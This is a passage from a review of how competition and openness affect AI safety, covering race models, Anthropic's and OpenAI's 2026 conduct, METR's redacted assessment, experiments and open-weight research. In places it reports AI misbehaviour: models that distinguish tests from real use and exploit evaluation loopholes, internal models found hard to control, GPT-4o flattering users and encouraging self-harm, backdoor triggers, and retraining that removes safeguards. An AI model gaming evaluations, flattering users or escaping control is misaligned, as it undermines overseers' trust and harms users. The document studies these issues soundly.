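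Ding proves that warnings always lower the risk if the laboratory's only reason to publish is to avoid its own losses from an accident. It would not publish a warning and accept a faster rival unless the warning made an accident less likely. The proof no longer holds if publishing also brings favourable publicity or a payment, because the laboratory may then publish for the reward. It also fails if the warning protects the laboratory's own customers while the faster race mainly endangers other people.

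The argument assumes that the rival still has a chance of catching up. Ding notes that news of an insurmountable lead would discourage the rival instead. Whether a real warning prompts a rival to try to catch up depends on how large it thinks the lead is and how much the warning implies about progress.

### Mythos and the Navier–Stokes problem

Ding's main example of a warning is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders fix the vulnerabilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Soon afterwards, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives selected security workers access to its own models.

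That sequence fits the theory but does not confirm it. OpenAI had been running its access programme since February, and may have been trying to help defenders by expanding it. Anthropic's announcement also included test scores, so competitors did not have to infer the model's strength from the warning alone. Ding acknowledges that no one can tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. OpenAI also made a large advance in hacking that month with GPT-5.5, but its developers had presumably done most of the work before they heard the warning.

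OpenAI's response to a mathematical rumour is better documented. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered prizes of $1 million each for solving seven problems. One was whether a smooth fluid flow, as described by the Navier–Stokes equations, could break down, with its speed growing without limit. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its researchers heard on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones, partly because of the rumour and partly because the model was performing so well. About 88 hours later, it had proved that a flow can break down.

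Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's solution cost millions of dollars and involved roughly 10,000 AI agents. Altman said the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and was "curious if ours could do it too". By OpenAI's own account, the rumour included nothing about how to solve the problem, but it prompted this effort within days.

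The rumour was also wrong. It came from work by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, not the Navier–Stokes problem itself. OpenAI learned this only when it contacted them after finishing its proof. Competitors form beliefs about each other's capabilities even when those are kept private, and a clear announcement from the two mathematicians might therefore have provoked a smaller response than the rumour did.

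Buckmaster disputes parts of OpenAI's account. According to Scientific American, he believes OpenAI already had a team on the problem and concentrated on one neglected part of it after hearing about his work. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI eventually agreed it had sent its first prompt after hearing this information. OpenAI says it did not see the pair's work or look at their data, though it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. If the company did learn which approach looked promising, it received a hint about methods as well as news of a rival's capability.

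In all the accounts, news about competitors changed what OpenAI did, but none of them shows that it took less care. OpenAI says it kept the monitoring and isolation it uses for all tests of its most advanced models. It also spent the money on demonstrating a model it was already training, which is not the same as rushing to build a more dangerous one. We would need different evidence to support step 4 of Bostrom's argument, in which a leading developer goes ahead without safeguards.

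### Restraint is harder to agree on in the dark

In the models so far, each developer makes one decision about safety or speed. Developers that compete for years can also respond to what the others do. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon expressed support. A company that agrees to slow down needs information about its rivals to tell whether they are slowing down too.

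In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh extended their model of pacing to cover hidden progress. Each firm's newest internal model stays secret until the firm deploys it after a fixed lag. A firm can therefore race for the length of the lag before its rival notices and starts racing too. If safety research advances at half of full speed and the lag is six months, the firm that races first gains a lead of three months of full-speed work, which its rival can't erase by racing afterwards.

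Whether pacing survives depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety research:

- If the danger is low, no lag is short enough to sustain pacing.
- If the danger is moderate, firms can sustain pacing only when the lag is below a certain length.
- If the danger is high enough, they can sustain it however long the lag is.

Suppose that, in the earlier example with safety research at half speed, the hazard is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh's formula then gives a maximum lag of about 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.61 at 0.9. Firms with more to fear from a disaster can tolerate more secrecy, because a firm that cheats also exposes itself to the disaster.

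However, two firms that can see each other's work almost immediately may still race if each expects the other to, because joint racing is an equilibrium in the model at every lag. The model also assumes that an AI system earns nothing and endangers nobody before deployment. If a company uses an unreleased system to speed up its own research, that assumption fails, and the company may gain more from a secret head start than the calculation implies.

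In Armstrong and colleagues' simple race, where knowledge raised the risk, a team learns how close its rival is and has no chance to punish or reward it later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a team learns whether its rival is keeping to a slower pace. Much the same disclosure can reveal both, because a company's current capabilities are the best evidence of how fast it has been moving. Disclosure is therefore more likely to help where developers already expect restraint from one another. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach.

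### What METR could say about Anthropic

Fudenberg and Koh name METR as the sort of outside evaluator that could shorten the lag by reporting on internal progress. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows how difficult that is. Anthropic let METR see extensive private data but kept the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence behind them, which Anthropic feared could help its competitors.

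METR had negotiated the right to state when Anthropic removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the removed material hard to describe without revealing it. Readers can therefore see where the gaps are but cannot check METR's reasoning. This matters because METR and Anthropic's own researchers thought much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

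The published conclusion itself discloses information about capabilities. Competitors now know that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, and they could take this as a reason to speed up. But the estimate is imprecise. METR's range ran from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At those speeds, four months of work would bring as much progress as about five months to a year did before, so two competitors could read the same assessment and reach quite different views of how far behind they were.

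Access to private data can still correct what a company tells the public. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version of the same report was less certain, giving a central estimate of just under twofold and calling a higher figure plausible. METR read that version and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

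Suppose rival companies had agreed to slow down once any of them crossed such a threshold. Anyone relying on Anthropic's public report might have concluded that no company had crossed it yet, while an evaluator with the private version could have questioned that. The evaluator would have needed to publish only a judgement that the other companies trusted, not the methods behind the speed-up. But such an agreement would require similar access to every participant, and Anthropic learned nothing from METR's assessment about how fast its competitors were moving.

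## Do people and companies take more risks when rivals are close?

Formal models show what developers would do if they understood their interests and acted on them, but people may be more reckless or more careful than that. Researchers have looked for evidence in a laboratory game, role-playing exercises and the records of scientists and programmers who compete to be first. AI companies' conduct is the most relevant evidence but the hardest to interpret, because several kinds of competition affect the companies at once.

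### An experiment with rival companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited volunteers online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. The volunteers played in pairs, each running a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same moment between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Each round also paid a small sum:

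| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Only a winner could suffer a "setback", which wiped out all these earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Under these rules, taking a small risk is very attractive. If two players choose Safe in all nine rounds, they tie and each earns 59 units. If one of them switches to Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step. With a maximum risk of 60 per cent, that player's chance of a setback is under 7 per cent and their expected earnings are about 103 units. With a maximum of 90 per cent, their expected earnings are still about 99 units.

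The data did not support the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They expected people facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent to play more safely than people facing 60 per cent, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time. They later added a third group, which faced a maximum risk of only 10 per cent and chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. People's general taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played.

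They then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe when their rival had just done so, with a coefficient of 0.607 (*p* = 0.002), which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. A player with an even chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move by the rival would choose it about 65 per cent of the time after an Unsafe one. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout. In a model that allows for this, the coefficient falls to 0.282 and narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057).

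The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives people to take risks, has weaker support. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, with a coefficient of −0.296 for each step of lead (*p* = 0.048). Without an adjustment for what the player did in the first round, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer significant (*p* = 0.113). The pattern also depends on what happened in the previous round, as one can see by adding up the regression's coefficients:

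| Who chose Unsafe in the previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step of lead |
|---|---|
| Neither player | −26% |
| Only the rival | −7% |
| Only the player | +19% |
| Both players | +23% |

Players who had just taken a risk were therefore slightly more likely to take another when they were ahead. These estimates are imprecise and do not establish causation, since players who lead have usually got there by choosing Unsafe. The rules may also explain some of the risk-taking by players who were behind, because anyone too far behind to win could choose Unsafe and collect the larger payment for the round without risking a setback.

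The experiment has further limits as a guide to AI. Every participant played against a rival, so the results cannot show how much risk competition adds. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas a disaster with AI could hurt everyone. The participants were mostly young adults playing for a few pounds, and executives with a company to lose may behave differently.

The experiment also did not vary openness, since all the players saw their rival's choices, progress and accumulated risk after every round. Its results still suggest that what rivals see affects the risks they take. If people respond to each other's choices, seeing a rival show restraint may encourage them to do the same, as the pacing agreements in Fudenberg and Koh's model require, but seeing a rival act recklessly may also make them more reckless.

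### Playing out the race to powerful AI

Role-playing exercises give people many more options than Safe and Unsafe, but they are much harder to control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams played the American and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent, and competed to build an AI system that would change society as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution. Each turn, they allocated their research effort and took up to two other actions, openly or in secret.

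When all research was public, the companies almost always ended up in a race. Company teams told governments that safety was important, but many neglected it until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to launch the final system whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns, and no team did. Games that included an earlier pause in development tended to end better.

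Nearly all the players must have known about the danger. At least 39 of the 43 games included people working in or training for AI development or governance, and in at least ten games, more than half the players already worked in those fields.

Public research could also produce the crowded finish that Bostrom feared. In one example, a published breakthrough allowed several companies to build the final system in the same turn. Each team then rolled dice to see whether its system was safe, and one unsafe system was enough for a bad ending. But secrecy did not prevent conflict, since teams often stole model weights or algorithms from one another, and in quite a few games the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it finishing.

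Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report how often races developed when research was secret, so the games cannot show whether publication made them more likely. The three facilitators had helped design the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and they used their own judgement to decide the results of many of the players' actions. They later drew their conclusions from memory, with the help of standard written records for 17 of the 43 games. Players may also launch a dangerous system to see how the story ends. The games are more useful for suggesting how a race could go wrong than for measuring how likely that is.

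### Scientists who fear being second

More detailed evidence comes from competition between real laboratories. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which includes objective measures of quality, such as how fine a detail the data can show. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used about 20,000 of these structures to study what happens when scientists fear that someone else will publish first.

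They first estimated how important each project would have looked at the start by predicting its citations from facts such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60 per cent more likely to involve rival teams than those at the 10th. Scientists also finished them over two months sooner, and the quality of the results was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

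Structures of important proteins might be lower in quality because those proteins are harder to study, so Hill and Stein compared most scientists with publicly funded groups whose job was to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups published about 20 per cent of their structures in journals, against more than 80 per cent for other scientists, and had less reason to worry about being first. The quality of their work also fell as the proteins became more important, but less steeply. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition. They estimate that it made other scientists finish the most important projects more than four months sooner and lowered the quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

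That estimate assumes that the extra difficulty of studying important proteins is the same for both kinds of scientist. It could be too low, because the public groups may also have felt some pressure. A comparison of human proteins with similar proteins from other species supports the same conclusion. Human proteins attract more competition because they matter more to medicine. Scientists finished work on them about two months faster, and the quality of that work was 0.2 standard deviations lower, even though the human proteins were slightly less complex on average.

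Hill and Stein also surveyed 309 structural biologists. They told some to imagine that another team was almost certainly working on the same project, and others that probably nobody was. The first group expected to finish in 11 months and the second in 17. But the first group planned only 3.4 per cent fewer checks, and 5 to 10 per cent fewer of the most substantial ones, such as repeating the main experiment. A larger survey in other sciences gave similar results. Either people do not like to admit they would skip checks, or hurrying mostly harms quality in ways a list of checks does not capture.

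The biologists hurried even though the penalty for coming second was moderate. A project that finishes second is nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top journal and receives 21 per cent fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight (2025). The biologists' behaviour suggests that a moderate advantage for the winner is enough to make people rush, whereas some models of the AI race assume that the winner takes everything.

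This doesn't show that they would accept a serious danger to save time. A low-quality protein structure harms nobody directly, and other scientists can redo the work. Later work recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, and Hill and Stein estimate that it has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. But developers who lose control of a very powerful AI system may not get a second attempt.

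Hill and Stein describe a secretive field in which teams cannot see how far their competitors have got, so openness among rivals did not cause this rush. In a presentation of their study, they note that researchers in the 1970s used to announce when they had grown crystals of a protein, an early step towards finding its structure. Other teams usually then left them to finish the work. This early disclosure ended races because rivals learned of another team's lead and respected it, but the custom collapsed as the field grew.

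However, scientists hurry partly because journals and colleagues give most of the credit to whoever publishes first. This pressure differs from the one Bostrom described, in which published work helps rivals catch up.

### Releasing first on Hugging Face

Open-weight models give many programmers the same starting point at the same time. When a company releases a popular one, people post adapted versions on Hugging Face, where other users can mark the ones they like. Liu, Kang and Yang (2026), in *Racing to Release*, examined 66,935 adaptations of 805 original models from 2024 to see whether users reward those who release early.

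Liu and colleagues found that later versions of a model had fewer likes, after allowing for how often people had downloaded each version and its original. A delay of 100 days went with roughly 10 per cent fewer likes, and twice as many competing versions in the same week went with 4 or 5 per cent fewer for each. Programmers who want attention therefore have a reason to publish quickly.

The penalty for lateness may be overstated, because Liu and colleagues counted all the likes on a single day in February 2026, when later models had had less time to collect them. The comparison between models with equal downloads is hard to interpret because downloads also measure popularity.

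More importantly, the study did not measure quality or safety, nor did it test whether programmers who faced more competition released sooner or skipped tests. Openness created this contest, because nobody could have adapted the original models without their weights. But the programmers were competing for recognition by modifying copies of those models, and few could have built a leading model of their own.

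### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Some AI companies have said that a competitor's behaviour could change their own precautions. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had really changed, and to announce the adjustment publicly. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy at the time, Anthropic similarly might lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The company reasoned that it would then be adding little to the total risk.

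This reasoning best fits unprotected open-weight models, though neither clause mentions openness. If anyone can download a model that gives dangerous help with biology, a closed company prevents little harm by making its own model refuse. The argument is much weaker for the control problem, because a second uncontrolled system adds another chance of disaster even if a competitor has already built one.

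The clauses show that companies expected to respond to one another, as the volunteers in the experiment did, but not that either company has used them to drop a safeguard. A developer may also include such an exception so that it can make a strict promise in all other cases.

### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. One person who tested GPT-4 before its 2023 release recalled having six months, while some testers of the reasoning model o3 had less than a week. People familiar with the process blamed pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

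This is the most direct report of competition reducing a safety measure at a leading company. Shorter testing is not always worse, because automated tests can cover in hours what used to take people weeks. But automated tests are less likely to reveal a danger nobody thought to look for, which is one reason to give outside experts more time.

An open-weight release may have contributed to the hurry. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Altman said that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. This is about as close as the public record comes to showing that one developer's publishing sped up another. But Altman did not say that OpenAI would test less. DeepSeek was also offering a capable model at a very low price, which would have put pressure on OpenAI even if DeepSeek had not released the weights. And OpenAI's strongest competitors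 at the time, including Google and Anthropic, sold closed models.

### Companies that waited

Companies have also held models back while rivals were close. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI then narrowed the gap between Claude and the best public models by launching ChatGPT, a closed product. Anthropic cited the smaller gap when it began selling Claude in March 2023. Its restraint ended as its apparent lead shrank, much as Bostrom's argument would predict. But the company said it had waited because it did not want to speed up the whole field. Releasing Claude would do so less once others had released similar systems.

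Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a stronger example of restraint, because the company gave up sales while OpenAI had a model with similar hacking ability. The security delay that Anthropic described to Mills also suggests that competition does not always override caution, though outsiders cannot tell how long the company waited or what it lost by waiting.

Mills's report also suggests that the pressure now falls on a different decision, which is what to do about models that may not be safe to release. Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Faisal (2026), summarising the report in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*, writes that researchers have found some of these models difficult or even impossible to control during internal tests.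 Staff are considering whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products to a limited group, or stop training more powerful models. Neither company has announced which it will choose.

Only ending such training would clearly slow the race. A model kept for internal use can still help its owner get further ahead, and Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

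### When caution pays

Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful. A business that needs an AI system to handle customer data will avoid one that leaks it, and a serious accident could bring lawsuits or new regulation. In some markets, a developer can win customers from a faster rival by being more reliable.

This works best when buyers can judge quality for themselves. Hill and Stein found that more drugs target proteins whose structures meet the standard of detail needed for drug design. Yet about 35 per cent of the structures from scientists outside the public groups missed that standard, although anyone could look up the measurement. Buyers find it much harder to judge whether an AI system would resist human control in an untested situation. They also have little reason to pay for protection against harm to other people, and no say over models that a company uses only internally.

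In the experiment, a setback wiped out a volunteer's earnings, something like a commercial penalty. Even so, the groups with the highest penalties chose Unsafe more than half the time. The prize for finishing just ahead was large, and a single risky choice added little to the chance of losing it. Companies would have a similar reason to take one more risk if they expected a large reward for a small lead and only a small added chance of an accident.

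In *We must pace the frontier*, Amodei calls for the whole industry to slow down, which fits the view that competition limits what one careful company can do. The heads of three rival companies supported him in public, but they gave up little by doing so. A leading company may also favor a joint slowdown because it would preserve its lead. All four companies keep their best models closed, and each could slow down without the others changing what they publish. They would still have to worry about open-weight developers a few months behind, who had not agreed to slow down and could use the pause to catch up.

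## Do outsiders make AI safer when they can study it?

Openness might justify a closer AI race if it let outsiders find dangers that developers miss. Anyone who downloads a model can test it without the developer's permission and publish the results, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. This lets regulators, charities and university researchers check what a company says about its own model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this case for releasing weights.

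Parts of the industry agree that openness helps safety. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other signatories had published a letter defending open-weight models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*, the letter said that such models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity". Nvidia also has a commercial reason to hold this view, since it sells the chips people need to run their own models.

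### Why safety might gain more than performance

Against this argument, Bostrom pointed out that keeping a system secret stops outside experts from making it more powerful as well as from making it safer. If openness helps both kinds of work equally, it speeds up both and still makes the race closer. Outside help is therefore a reason for openness only if it improves safety more than performance.

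Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom work on safety, and publishing its models attracts 500 equally productive outsiders. If 100 of the outsiders work on safety, safety research doubles while other research grows by 44 per cent. If only 40 do, safety research grows by 40 per cent and other research by 51 per cent, so safety's share of the research falls.

Bostrom thought outside scrutiny might help safety more than capability, because developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily. A team that overrates its model's mathematical ability will soon see the model fail a test, but a team that overrates its model's safety may find out only when something goes wrong. Outsiders may judge the project more soberly because they have not spent years on it. Bostrom compared this to the debate over experiments that make dangerous flu viruses easier to transmit, in which epidemiologists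 offered an outside view of the flu researchers' work.

He presented this as speculation, and it matters only if developers are too optimistic. He also noted that safety research may be harder to divide among many people working separately, in which case outsiders would speed up other research more than safety research.

Outside researchers may also put more of their effort into safety than companies do, because they and their funders have less to gain from a company's profits. A company receives only part of the value of its safety work, since safety benefits everyone, whereas a better-performing model brings in customers.

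But Bostrom acknowledged that outsiders have selfish motives too. They may find improving performance more fun than working on safety, or a better way to show off their skill. Less conscientious contributors could also dilute the efforts of a developer that cares unusually strongly about safety. He warned, though, that most groups probably believe they are exceptionally altruistic, whether or not they are, so they could easily use this argument to excuse secrecy.

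### What researchers do with the weights

Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned well-known open-weight models. They found that 258 needed the weights. Many of those used a model in more than one way, so the shares below add up to more than 100 per cent.

| What researchers did with the model | Share of papers | Possible with a closed model? |
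|---|---|---|
| Retrained it for a particular task or subject | 67% | To a limited extent |
| Examined its internal workings | 27% | To a limited extent |
| Compressed it to need less computing power | 27% | No |
| Modified it in other ways | 16% | No |
| Continued its general training | 8% | No |
| Combined it with other models | 8% | No |
| Measured how it ran on different hardware | 1% | No |

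Researchers who used closed models mostly prompted them and studied the answers. Miller and colleagues needed a separate search to find eight papers in which researchers had retrained a closed model. OpenAI's retraining service accepted only 512 megabytes of data, offered few settings and did not let researchers see what had changed inside the model.

Miller and colleagues counted research of every kind, but the weights are especially important for interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. Much of this work is impossible without access to those calculations. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counted 2,328 safety papers at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019, and 657 of them were about interpretability, more than any other area. Some of the interpretability papers came from AI companies, which can examine their own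 closed models, but outsiders mostly depend on published weights.

Open weights also let people check old results, because researchers can keep a copy of the model and run it again later. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 42,019 papers on language technology published since 2023. About 54 per cent used an open-weight model, 48 per cent used a closed one from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and some used both. A third of the closed-model papers used at least one model that its developer had shut down by June 2026, so nobody could repeat those experiments through an official service.

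### Three findings that depended on access

Retraining a model for a harmless purpose can accidentally weaken its safeguards. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that the damage can vary substantially with details that seem unimportant, such as the random number that starts the retraining. One safety test of one retrained model may therefore be misleading. The researchers also tested the closed model GPT-4o-mini, but OpenAI seemed to be adding protections they couldn't see, which obscured the effect they wanted to measure.

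Other researchers have studied what happens if a model never learns dangerous material. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 project in which filtering the training data greatly reduced a model's knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. Another team found that a different version of the technique did not work on gpt-oss. To test whether such a safeguard lasts, researchers must try to retrain the model, and they also need to know what was in its training data, which the weights alone don't reveal.

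A third line of research changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity while it runs, which nobody can do through an ordinary chat window. In 2025 Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues studied a small model with a planted flaw that made it behave badly whenever its input contained a certain trigger. They found an adjustment that almost always prevented this, then translated it for two larger models. The trigger had worked nearly every time in those models, but after the adjustment it worked less than 5 per cent of the time.

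Casper and colleagues cite Sayash Kapoor and others on the benefits of open models, and add that DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. OpenAI's o1 had similar abilities, but outsiders could not look inside it.

### The same weights help capability research

Outsiders also use open-weight models to improve performance. Of the 174 papers in Miller and colleagues' sample that retrained a model, 149 used new data, usually to increase the model's knowledge or skill. In 2022 university researchers used GPT-2 to demonstrate a faster way for language models to process long texts. The method saved memory and computing power, and at least seven other papers in the sample used it.

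Some work helps both safety and performance. Researchers at the University of Virginia and Princeton found a simpler way to train models to behave as people want. They tested it on two open-weight models and claimed that one of the resulting models was the strongest of its size at the time.

Miller and colleagues did not sort their papers into safety and capability research, so their figures can't show which gained more. The conference count roughly indicates what researchers choose to work on. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026. If outsiders divide their time in about the same way, they raise safety's share of all research only when companies devote less than 8.3 per cent of their own research to it.

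The trend somewhat supports Bostrom's hope about outsiders' motives. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to organisations or funders listed as active in AI safety. In 2026, only 150 of 954 were, so most of the growth came from elsewhere. But an AI model sorted the papers from their titles and abstracts, and the count leaves out related topics such as fairness. It also doesn't show whether open weights caused the growth.

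A better reason to think that published weights favour safety is that outsiders who want to study a model's internal workings may have no other way to do so. Companies' engineers already have their own models to improve, so another company's weights may add little to their work. Publishing weights could therefore increase safety research by a larger proportion than capability research, even if most people who download them have no interest in safety.

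This argument is much weaker for training methods. A competitor can apply a published training method to its own next model, but a safety researcher can often work with just the finished weights. Weights help competitors too, though, as the small reasoning models built with R1 showed.

### Nobody can recall a released model

Finding a fault is most useful when somebody can fix it for everyone. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the company's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop offering that model but could not remove the copies people already had.

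The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that other people may not adopt it. It also noted that flaws found in open models can reveal flaws in closed ones. The developer of a closed model can then fix the problem for all its users, while people with old copies of the open model may remain exposed to it.

Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards by switching off any separate filter that came with it or by retraining the model to stop refusing requests. Casper and colleagues write that thousands of open-weight text models have been retrained this way, and that enough retraining can undo the safeguards on any model. Protections can only make this harder to do. Bengio and colleagues recognise the research benefits of open weights but give the same warnings about recall and safeguards.

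Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, so testing before release is especially important. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four evaluation practices they proposed, and most met none. Outsiders can run some of the missing tests after release, but by then the developer can no longer withhold the model.

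Some defenders of openness reply that a model is only one part of the system people use. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, argues that safety depends at least as much on the whole system as on the model. A hospital, for example, could put its own checks around an open-weight model and share them with other hospitals. This helps people who want their systems to be safe, but does little about developers who leave the checks out to save time, the kind Bostrom worried about.

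Because a release can't be undone, it also limits how a company can respond if the race becomes more dangerous. The company can stop publishing new models, but competitors keep what they learned from the old ones. That knowledge loses value as the field advances, so a company that wants to keep its future lead risks less by releasing an old model than by releasing its latest one.

### Do the findings apply to the strongest models?

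Outsiders can study only the models they have access to. In Dong and colleagues' survey, half of the open-weight models whose size was known had at most 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. Models this small are popular because a university can run them on modest hardware, but they are much less capable than the best closed models.

Some dangers may appear only in more capable systems. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Findings from a small model that can't do this may not apply to a larger one that can. Methods for reading a model's internal activity could still work on the larger model, but someone would have to test them on it.

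In *Position* (2025), Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues at the AI company Martian argue that safety methods do reliably carry over from small models to large ones. Their direct evidence includes Oozeer's experiment and a similar one by another team. The second team also found that models with 1 to 70 billion parameters represent words in similar ways, but the largest model either team transferred an adjustment to was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. These experiments show that some methods work across small models of different sizes, but the gap in size between those models and the largest closed ones is much bigger.

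Models differ in safety training as well as size, and both differences matter. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested how easily people could get AI agents to do harmful things. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was competitive with closed models on harmless tasks, but direct attacks on it succeeded 70 per cent of the time, and it was substantially less safe than every closed model in the test. A researcher who studied only gpt-oss could badly overestimate how often the same attacks would succeed against OpenAI's closed models.

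However, closed models also differ from one another. *SciHazard* (2026) compared 31 models' responses to dangerous scientific requests. The closed models refused more often, 58 per cent of the time against 44 per cent for the open ones. When models did answer, the average harm scores were similar, at 2.5 for closed models and 2.6 for open ones, but individual closed models ranged from 1.8 to 3.4. Whether a model is open is therefore a poor guide to how harmful its answers will be, and a finding about one closed model may not apply to another.

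The models that outsiders study are also increasingly Chinese. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles. In 2026, 44 per cent of those that used a single family of language models used an open-weight one. Recent growth came from Chinese families such as Qwen and DeepSeek, while use of Llama and Mistral fell. American companies benefit from this research only where their own models work in similar ways.

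Upadhyay and colleagues propose that every leading company release a small "analog" of each major model, trained on the same data and partly on the large model's answers. The analog would have 0.5 to 5 per cent as many parameters, and they estimate that one with 8 billion parameters would cost under $100,000. Researchers could then study something closer to the closed model.

They believe such a model would be too weak to replace the commercial product, but it might still help competitors. DeepSeek made its small reasoning models in much the same way, and one of them came fairly close to R1 on a science test. The more closely an analog resembles the original, the more both safety researchers and rivals can learn from it.

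### What outside evaluators of closed models can see

A company can instead give selected outsiders access to a model without publishing it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access:

- With black-box access, evaluators can give the model prompts and read its answers, sometimes including its written reasoning.
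- With grey-box access, they can also see some internal information, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.
- With white-box access, they can examine all its internal activity and retrain it.

Most outside evaluators get only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They also have little time. For example, Apollo Research, which tests AI models, and Britain's AISI had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues note that some recent evaluators have had more time and could read the model's reasoning, but arrangements remain inconsistent, and evaluators often can't verify what companies tell them.

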